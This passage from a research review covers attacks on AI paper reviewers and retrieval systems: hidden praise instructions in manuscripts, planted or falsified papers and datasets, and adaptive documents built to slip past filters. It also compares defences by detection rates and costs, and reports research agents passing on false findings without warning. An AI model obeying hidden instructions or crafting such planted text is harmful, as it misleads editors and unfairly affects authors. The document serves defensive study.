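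The researchers tested the detector on equal numbers of clean papers, papers with known instructions and papers with instructions that were new to it. It caught 92.9% of the manipulated texts and raised no false alarms on the clean ones, for an overall accuracy of 95%. Its accuracy on manipulated figures was 93.5%. A language model that read the whole paper and looked for instructions flagged every paper, including the clean ones, and a general content-moderation service flagged none.

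The detector also found the instructions in all 17 real arXiv papers tested, whereas GPT-4o found them in 11. But these examples were already public, and many resemble one another. The researchers did not test an adaptive attack, such as an instruction worded to be unlike anything in the detector's collection. A conference would also need a very low rate of false alarms. Even at 0.1%, a conference with 20,000 honest submissions would wrongly suspect 20 authors of misconduct.

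### When the paper is only background

Both studies put the hidden instruction in the paper under review. Nobody appears to have tested what happens when an AI reviewer retrieves a paper with a hidden instruction while evaluating someone else's.

Brown found the preprint by searching Google Scholar for typical instructions, so the search engine had indexed text that human readers could hardly see. A retriever that stores the full text of PDFs would probably pick up this text too, but one that stores only titles and abstracts would miss it unless the instruction was in the abstract.

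Geng and colleagues' attack on question answering showed that models can obey instructions in retrieved documents. They wrote their documents for that purpose, whereas the instructions in the known papers were meant to win praise for the manuscripts that contained them. If an AI reviewer obeyed one of those instructions while reviewing a different manuscript, the effect would depend on how it processes background papers.

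A system like Jiang and Ng's first summarises some of the papers it retrieves. If one of them contains an instruction to praise the paper, the summary could exaggerate what that older work achieved, which might make the new manuscript look less original. A system that reads everything together might apply the instruction to the manuscript and raise its score. In either case, the instruction would affect an author who had nothing to do with it.

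The instruction would probably also have less effect in a retrieved paper than in the manuscript under review, because the reviewer's prompt identifies the manuscript as the paper to judge and the retrieved paper is one of several sources. An attacker could get around this by writing the instruction to suit background reading, perhaps by mentioning a rival's topic. A simple test would be to add the same doctored papers to the literature retrieved for clean manuscripts, and compare the scores with those given when undoctored copies are used instead.

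### Has anyone attacked the literature to influence AI?

In February 2026 Wang and colleagues knew of no confirmed attack on datasets of academic papers, and there still appears to be none. The hidden instructions found since then are aimed at whoever reviews the manuscript, and paper mills sell publications to researchers who want to advance their careers. Both add bad documents to the corpus, but neither seems intended to bias an AI reviewer's training data or searches.

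The bixonimania experiment comes closest, but the researchers who ran it wanted people to discover the hoax, and it targeted medical answers, not the assessment of papers.

Falsified research data can also mislead AI systems. In July 2026 Gyevnár and colleagues described a scenario in which someone uploads a falsified copy of an open dataset for AI research agents to find, and called it "so far unobserved". They tested it on three agents, keeping the falsified data in private repositories that looked public to the agents. In 49.56% of 450 runs, the agent's final report contained the false finding without any warning. The agents flagged the manipulation in only 6% of runs, and some questioned the genuine dataset instead. These agents analysed data rather than reviewing papers, but they too had to decide which retrieved source to trust.

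The lack of confirmed attacks is only weak evidence that none has happened. Brown could find a hidden instruction by searching for the words it was likely to contain. A planted paper that makes a false claim in ordinary scientific language contains no such words, and a backdoor doesn't show up in reviews of papers that lack the trigger.

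## Defences that vet, filter or outvote retrieved documents

Retraction lookups and detectors for hidden instructions both miss a planted paper that simply makes a false claim, and removing a backdoor from the model leaves planted papers in the literature it reads. Defences against planted documents rely on other clues, such as documents that resemble each other too closely or one that contradicts the rest. Their developers mostly tested them on factual questions, where losing a few honest documents does little harm. An AI reviewer may need one particular paper, so the honest papers a defence discards matter as much as the planted ones it catches.

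### Auditing the corpus before indexing

A check before indexing runs once per document and does not slow searches. The simplest check discards text with high perplexity, assuming that attack text is garbled. The survey *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) concludes that fluent planted text has made this check largely ineffective. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) found that a perplexity threshold missed all the passages Zou and colleagues wrote for Natural Questions.

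Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanBase*, look for documents that resemble each other instead. Their method computes an embedding for every document and links each document to its nearest neighbours. It then deletes every link whose similarity falls below

threshold = μ + zσ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of a sample of the links, and z sets how strict the audit is. If μ were 0.70, σ 0.05 and z 3, only pairs with a similarity above 0.85 would stay linked. Any group of three or more documents that are all linked to each other counts as malicious, and the audit removes it.

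The method assumes that attackers plant several similar documents per question, as Zou and colleagues did. Against their attack on HotpotQA, the audit cut the success rate from 97% to 6%. Jin and colleagues also tried attacks with fewer or less similar documents. Some of these largely evaded the audit but succeeded less often.

That trade-off may not protect an AI reviewer. One or two planted papers can't form a group of three by themselves, and a single false precedent may be enough to make a manuscript look unoriginal. The scientific literature also contains honest groups of near-duplicates, such as the preprint, conference version and journal version of one study. An audit that deleted all three would remove the work from the corpus. Jin and colleagues found that wrongly deleted documents hardly mattered because other documents repeated the same facts. But often no other paper repeats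 a close precedent. The strict setting of the drug graph's plausibility filter also removed many true links.

An operator can also check where each document came from. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026) cites earlier work showing that such checks do not stop an insider with valid credentials. Any author with a preprint account is in much the same position, because the record of origin would be correct even if the paper's claim were false. Only someone who controls the index can audit it, so a conference whose AI reviewer searches the open web would have to rely on the search company.

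### Filtering what the search returns

A filter that runs after retrieval needs no control over the corpus. It examines the documents retrieved for a query and passes on those that look safe. TrustRAG, one of the best-known filters, first removes tight clusters of similar documents, then removes documents that conflict with the model's internal knowledge.

Kumar and Sahaym ran several published filters on general, medical, financial and legal questions and measured how many honest documents each one removed. The times are for an ordinary desktop processor.

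| Filter | What it looks for | Honest documents removed | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Unpredictable text | 0.3% | 0.5 s |
| RAGDefender | Closely clustered documents | 5.7% | 0.02 s |
| RAGuard | Uneven predictability, unusual similarity to the query | 9.8% | 0.5 s |
| TrustRAG, first stage only | Tight clusters | 24.4% | 0.1 s |
| Contradiction filter | Documents that conflict with others | 42.0% | 7.3 s |

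If TrustRAG's errors were spread evenly across documents, its first stage would delete a given paper about a quarter of the time, even when that paper was the only one that anticipated a manuscript. The manuscript would then look new, just as it would if its author had used planted papers to push the earlier paper out of the results.

Published detection rates also depend on how the test documents were made. The code that Zou and colleagues released puts the target question, word for word, at the start of every planted passage. Kumar and Sahaym deleted the question and changed nothing else. The search still returned 93% of the passages, but the share that RAGuard missed rose from 19.1% to 76.3%. In another test, they padded short medical passages to the length of genuine ones, and TrustRAG's first stage went from missing none to missing 82.7%. Of the 21 published evaluations they surveyed,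 at least eight used passages that contained the question, and twelve gave no false-alarm rate for the recommended setting. A planted paper is unlikely to contain an AI reviewer's search query word for word, so the lower detection rates are a better guide to how these defences would perform in paper review.

Their own filter failed despite a good summary statistic. After the padding, it still scored a random planted passage as more suspicious than a random honest one about 95% of the time, but 98.6% of planted passages scored below the fixed threshold for removal and got through. Lowering the threshold until the filter removed 5% of honest documents cut the misses to 32.1%. An operator could choose that threshold using honest documents alone.

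Newer filters have similar weaknesses. *GuardRAG* (2026) removes suspicious clusters of documents. The paper acknowledges that a few planted documents may form too weak a pattern to detect, and that honest documents that agree closely may look like a coordinated attack. *RAGSentinel* (2026) removes outliers, and guarantees its filtering as long as most of the retrieved documents are honest. It also assumes that the attacker has no access to the encoder it uses to compare documents. In a scientific corpus, a set of replications could look like a suspicious cluster, and the first paper to contradict a consensus could look like an outlier.

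### Separate answers and a vote

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, which limits how much each document can affect the final answer, without trying to recognise planted documents. The model answers the question once per document, seeing only that document each time, and a separate step combines the answers. A planted document can't affect an answer drawn from another document, so m planted documents control at most m answers.

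With multiple-choice questions, each retrieved document's answer can count as one vote. Suppose that at most m of the documents are planted. If the leading choice among the honest answers is ahead of the runner-up by more than m votes, the planted documents can't change the result, even if they all support the runner-up. With ten documents and one planted, an honest vote of five to three is safe, but at five to four the planted document could force a tie.

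Votes are harder to count when the answers are free text. One version of RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each answer, keeps those that occur in enough of the answers, and has the model write a final answer from those keywords alone. Another version adds up the probabilities that the separate runs give to each possible next word.

The guarantee covers every possible planted text, including one written by an attacker who knows the whole system. Xiang and colleagues calculated that, with one of ten documents planted, two small open models were guaranteed to answer 69 to 71% of a set of recent news questions correctly in multiple-choice form and 31 to 38% as short free answers. The defence did better against the attacks they tried, which succeeded at most 15% of the time. Without it, some had succeeded more than 90% of the time.

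RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary RAG. It barely affected the accuracy of most short answers but lowered the quality of longer texts. In one case, the average score for short biographies fell from 78.4 to 64.8 out of 100 with no attack under way. The guarantee no longer held when five of the ten documents were planted.

### A vote on scores

A reviewer that gives scores could combine them by taking the median. In an invented example, an AI reviewer scores a manuscript nine times, reading one retrieved paper each time, and gives these scores:

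4, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 7, 7

The mean is 5.67 and the median, the fifth score in order, is 6. Two planted papers now replace a paper that led to a 5 and one that led to a 6. If both planted papers lead to a 10, the mean rises to 6.67 and the median stays at 6. If both lead to a 0, the mean falls to 4.44 and the median to 5.

There is a general limit on how far the median can move. Let k be odd, let h = (k + 1)/2 be the middle position, and let s(i) be the i-th lowest honest score. If an attacker replaces at most m scores, with m smaller than h, then

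s(h − m) ≤ new median ≤ s(h + m)

To push the median above s(h + m), an attacker needs at least h scores above that value. At most h − 1 − m of the honest scores are above it, and m replacements bring the total to only h − 1. The same argument works in the other direction. For the example, which uses a scale from 0 to 10, the table gives the full range an attacker could reach by choosing which scores to replace.

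| Planted papers among nine | Range of the mean | Range of the median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.67 | 6 |
| 1 | 4.89–6.33 | 5–6 |
| 2 | 4.11–6.89 | 5–6 |
| 3 | 3.44–7.44 | 5–7 |
| 4 | 2.78–8.00 | 4–7 |
| 5 | 2.11–8.44 | 0–10 |

An operator who sees only the final nine scores can use the same rule in reverse. If at most two papers are planted, the honest median lies between the third and seventh observed scores. With the two planted 10s, the third score is 5 and the seventh is 7.

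A guaranteed range can still be too wide to be useful. Two planted papers can lower the median here from 6 to 5, which is enough to reject the manuscript if the acceptance threshold is 6. That drop is about three times the 0.31 points that GPT 5.1 deducted when Wang and colleagues gave it a slanted background. A panel with less scattered scores would have a narrower range.

A more serious problem is that voting does not limit m, the number of planted papers among those retrieved. Zou and colleagues' documents took nearly all the places in a list of five. An author who picks an unusual term for a manuscript and uses it in several planted papers might also fill most of the list. Cost is less of an obstacle, since nine separate runs would cost less than nine dollars per paper at the price AAAI-26 paid for its reviews.

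### Successors to RobustRAG

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) keeps a separate answer for each document but uses these answers only to choose documents. A small language model checks every pair of answers for a contradiction. The system then finds the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other, breaking ties in favour of higher-ranked documents. The main model reads the chosen documents together and writes the final answer.

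The table shows results for GPT-4o mini with ten documents. In the attacked conditions, the top-ranked document contained a prompt injection. Shen and colleagues report similar trends for documents with false facts.

| Method | Natural Questions, no attack | Natural Questions, attacked | Biographies, no attack | Biographies, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 66.6% | 31.2% | 81.0 | 65.6 |
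| RobustRAG | 60.4% | 57.6% | 61.2 | 60.4 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0% | 59.6% | 80.1 | 77.9 |

Reading the surviving documents together recovered nearly all the quality that RobustRAG had lost on biographies. If the contradiction check made no mistakes and fewer than half of the documents were planted, the method would keep exactly the honest ones. The guarantee for an imperfect check is weaker, because it holds only for long lists in which at most a fifth of the documents are planted, and the check must still be very accurate. With eight honest documents, it would have to report a false contradiction between two honest answers less than about 6% of the time. The model Shen and colleagues used is 91% accurate on a standard test and 70% on a deliberately difficult one. These figures are for a slightly different task, but they don't suggest that the check would meet this condition.

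Honest papers also disagree. The contradiction filter that removed 42% of honest documents in Kumar and Sahaym's tests was their version of this method.

*PRA-RAG* (2026) lets the model use several documents at once by drawing random subsets of three from the eight retrieved texts, then combining the results in a way meant to limit the influence of planted text. Larger subsets are more likely to include a planted text. If one of the eight texts is planted, it appears in 37.5% of the possible subsets, so most remain clean. If two are planted, 36 of the 56 possible subsets (64%) contain at least one of them, whereas single documents would still have a clean majority of six to two.

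### Why voting suits novelty badly

Judging novelty often requires reading several papers together. One earlier paper may introduce a technique and another may describe the problem, so that the manuscript's combination of the two is obvious. A model that reads each paper separately would wrongly classify the manuscript as new both times, so voting would not correct the error. Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG only on questions that a single document can answer. They suggest splitting harder questions into simpler ones, but it isn't clear how a reviewer would split "is this combination obvious?"

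A single decisive paper causes the opposite problem. If one of nine papers describes the manuscript's exact method and the other eight are only related, the separate ratings for originality might be eight 8s and a 2. The median is 8, so the real precedent has no effect on the score. A false precedent would have no effect either, but a reviewer that ignores both isn't checking novelty.

RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG let the model answer "I don't know" when a document is irrelevant, and then drop that answer. In a novelty check, the model might answer "I don't know" for all eight related papers, leaving the precedent as the only vote. The precedent would then be accepted whether it was real or false. Voting helps only when several unpoisoned documents address the same point, as they might when a reviewer checks whether a drug lowers blood pressure or how well a standard method usually performs.

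### Detection from the model's internal activity

Tan, Luan and colleagues (2024), in *RevPRAG*, detect poisoned answers by inspecting the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it processes text) while it answers. They first attacked a RAG system to collect examples of correct and poisoned answers. For each example, they recorded the activations in every layer at the last token of the input. They then trained a small neural network to place examples of the same kind close together. The method labels a new answer as correct or poisoned according to the nearest known example.

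On Natural Questions, the detector caught 98.2 to 99.4% of poisoned answers from five open models and wrongly flagged 0.6 to 1.9% of correct ones. It deletes no documents, so evidence is lost only if someone acts on a false alarm. It does not identify which document caused a poisoned answer.

The method requires access to the activations, which companies don't normally give to customers of a closed model such as the GPT-5 that AAAI-26 used. It also needs labelled examples of the attack. By default, the training examples came from Zou and colleagues' attack, so the detector may partly have learned to recognise that attack's format. The models tested had between 1.5 and 13 billion parameters, and their answers were short and either right or wrong. Reviews would be harder to label, because a harsh review may be fair.

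### Tracing a bad output to its source

Some defences start from a known bad output and trace it to the texts that caused it. RAGForensics, described in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), retrieves the texts most relevant to the query and identifies those responsible for the wrong answer. It repeats this until no poisoned text remains near the top of the results. RAGOrigin, from *Who Taught the Lie?* (2025), narrows the corpus to a set of candidates, gives each a responsibility score and sets a separate cut-off for each case. The method in *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) masks parts of the retrieved text and runs the model again to find the exact passage that caused the error. An operator could then hide one false sentence and keep the rest of the document.

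All three tracing methods need somebody to notice the error. A rejected author might notice it if the review names the paper that supposedly came first, but an author whose weak manuscript benefited from planted papers won't complain. Tracing also comes too late for the first victim, although it could protect later ones, particularly if a planted survey article affects many manuscripts in one subfield.

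Masking and rerunning works well when the answer flips from wrong to right. A score is noisier. If two reviews of an unchanged paper differ with a standard deviation of 0.68 points, as Vasu and colleagues' figures for GPT-5.5 imply, then tracing a 0.3-point drop to one retrieved paper would take about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.68² / 0.3² ≈ 40

reviews with that paper and 40 without it. It would be much cheaper to trace a factual statement in the review, such as "this method already exists". A system that works from a knowledge graph may not be traceable at all, because the graph's descriptions may not record which paper they came from.

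### Thirteen attacks against seven defences

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) compared 13 attacks and seven defences under the same conditions in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. The table shows the success rates of two of the attacks on Natural Questions, with GPT-4o mini reading five documents.

| Defence | Question plus false answer | True answer called outdated |
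|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 88% |
| Rewording the question | 62% | 83% |
| Perplexity filter | 60% | 89% |
| Filter on embedding length | 61% | 89% |
| AstuteRAG (resolves conflicts between sources) | 58% | 69% |
| InstructRAG (has the model explain which text is useful) | 57% | 62% |
| RobustRAG | 31% | 26% |
| TrustRAG | 5% | 4% |

The first attack is Zou and colleagues' method. It was less effective here than in their own experiments, which the benchmark researchers attribute to the different answering model. The two simple filters gave almost no protection. TrustRAG appears to do very well against the attacks that aimed at a particular false answer, with 68 to 72% of answers correct, but the researchers judged its protection across the whole benchmark to be partial.

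Adding more correct documents also helped. For most of the original questions, the search returned only one correct text. When Zhang, Xin and colleagues added many more, the first attack's success rate fell from 62% to 11%, then to 3% in the largest version. The second attack's rate fell from 88% to 50%, then to 20%. This helps an AI reviewer check a well-studied fact, but a conference can't use it to protect a judgement of novelty, because it can't commission extra papers that describe the one real precedent.

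### Attacks designed to pass the defences

TrustRAG's good results hide a drawback, which *CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured on questions whose answers the model could not already know. NeoQA is a dataset about fictional events, while HotpotQA draws on Wikipedia. The measurements are for a Llama model with no attack under way.

| Dataset | Documents TrustRAG removed | Accuracy without retrieval | Accuracy with retrieval | Accuracy with TrustRAG |
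|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 12.8% | 37.2% | 49.1% | 43.7% |
| NeoQA | 91.5% | 3.3% | 29.1% | 5.8% |

TrustRAG kept just over half of the accuracy gained from retrieval on HotpotQA, but only about a tenth on NeoQA. Changing its threshold didn't help, since accuracy on NeoQA never rose above 12.6%. A model can still answer correctly without the lost documents if it learned the answer in training, so the defence seems to reduce accuracy very little on old benchmarks. New manuscripts are more like NeoQA, because much of the relevant work may be too recent to be in the model's training data.

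Jung and colleagues also designed an adaptive attack. Their planted documents mix false claims with accurate text on the topic, leave out the target question and differ enough from each other to avoid forming a cluster. With GPT-5.4 mini on HotpotQA, the attack succeeded 57 to 76% of the time against six of the seven defences tested, and 24% of the time against the seventh, TrustRAG. It succeeded 61% of the time against RobustRAG, because the ten planted documents per question often outnumbered the clean ones in the search results.

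The attack's average success against three open models was only 25 to 35% on Natural Questions and MS MARCO. The method also replaces words to spread the documents apart, and the published samples are close to gibberish. Automated filters let them through, but a moderator at a preprint server would probably reject them. The experiment shows that the filters depend on clues an attacker can remove, but not that such text could pass as a paper.

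In *The Web Doesn't Sit Still*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether warning a model helps. This is not the team that tested slanted background on AI reviewers. They attacked search agents built on five models as the agents answered questions that require several steps. A language model forged documents and improved its strategies over three rounds, based on which documents had worked. In one condition, the agents' instructions described the attacker's current strategies, which is more than a real operator would know.

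The researchers counted it as harm if an agent accepted the forgery as evidence, or if it noticed a conflict and refused to answer. In their first-round results, averaged over the five models and three datasets, warnings reduced acceptance from about 27% to 17% but reduced refusals only from 48% to 44%. In the third round, with updated warnings, acceptance was still about 17% and refusals were about 48%, so refusals made up most of the 65% total.

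Warnings helped some models much more than others. On HotpotQA, GLM-5.1 was correct and unaffected by the forgery on 92% of questions without an attack, 30% under the first-round attack and 82% once warned. DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed at 11% with or without the warning. In a separate comparison on the same dataset, keyword and perplexity filters hardly reduced the harm, RobustRAG reduced it moderately, and warnings reduced it most.

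A system's refusal to answer is less of a problem in reviewing if a person can take over. An editor can use a report that the sources conflict about whether a method is new. If the system always had to produce a score, the score would hide that conflict.

### Measures that suit reviewing

Four simpler measures fit the way reviewing works. Experiments on AI reviewers have tested parts of them, though mostly without planted papers.

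The first defence is to restrict the sources. AAAI-26 told its model to disregard preprints, but Biswas and colleagues did not plant any papers to test whether the model followed the instruction. A hard filter by venue would be more reliable, but it would exclude the recent preprints that most often anticipate work in a fast-moving field, and it wouldn't stop paper mills, which publish in journals. A compromise would be to let the system read preprints but require an editor to confirm any criticism it bases on one.

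Showing citations takes almost no extra work. Wang and colleagues recommend making the model cite its evidence and linking each claim to the passage that supports it, but their experiments on AI reviewers did not test either. The AAAI-26 citation check tested only whether the cited works existed. A link to the passage would be more useful, because an editor could see when a harsh verdict on novelty rests on one abstract from an unknown group, and the author could object. A person should handle the objection, since both models in the rebuttal test raised their scores in response to confident replies that contained no evidence.

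A second run without retrieval can show when the search has changed a verdict. In Sternlicht and colleagues' comparison, with no attack, retrieval changed about 15% of GPT-5.4's verdicts on novelty, and the verdict with retrieval was wrong in nearly half of those cases. A disagreement between the runs is therefore useful only as a reason to look more closely, since it gives almost no indication of which run to trust. At a conference with 1,000 submissions, about 150 would need checking, which would take 25 hours at ten minutes each.

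The editor should spend those minutes on the sources that decided the verdict. To find them, the system can remove each cited paper in turn and see whether the verdict changes, repeating each test a few times to allow for random variation. Judging a source by how it reads won't be enough, because human readers missed most of Qian's planted passages and struggled with the forged drug abstracts. The editor will learn more by checking when the source first appeared, whether its text has changed since, who wrote it, and whether anyone unconnected with its authors has used the method it claims to introduce. A genuine new paper may fail the last check, so the editor should ask an expert about a paper that fails it rather than exclude it automatically.

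This procedure works best against a false precedent, which can do harm only if the review mentions it. When planted papers push a real precedent out of the results, the review may cite nothing suspicious. The run without retrieval could expose the gap if the model can cite the missing paper from its training data alone. Otherwise, the editor would need a second search with different wording or a human reviewer who knows the field.
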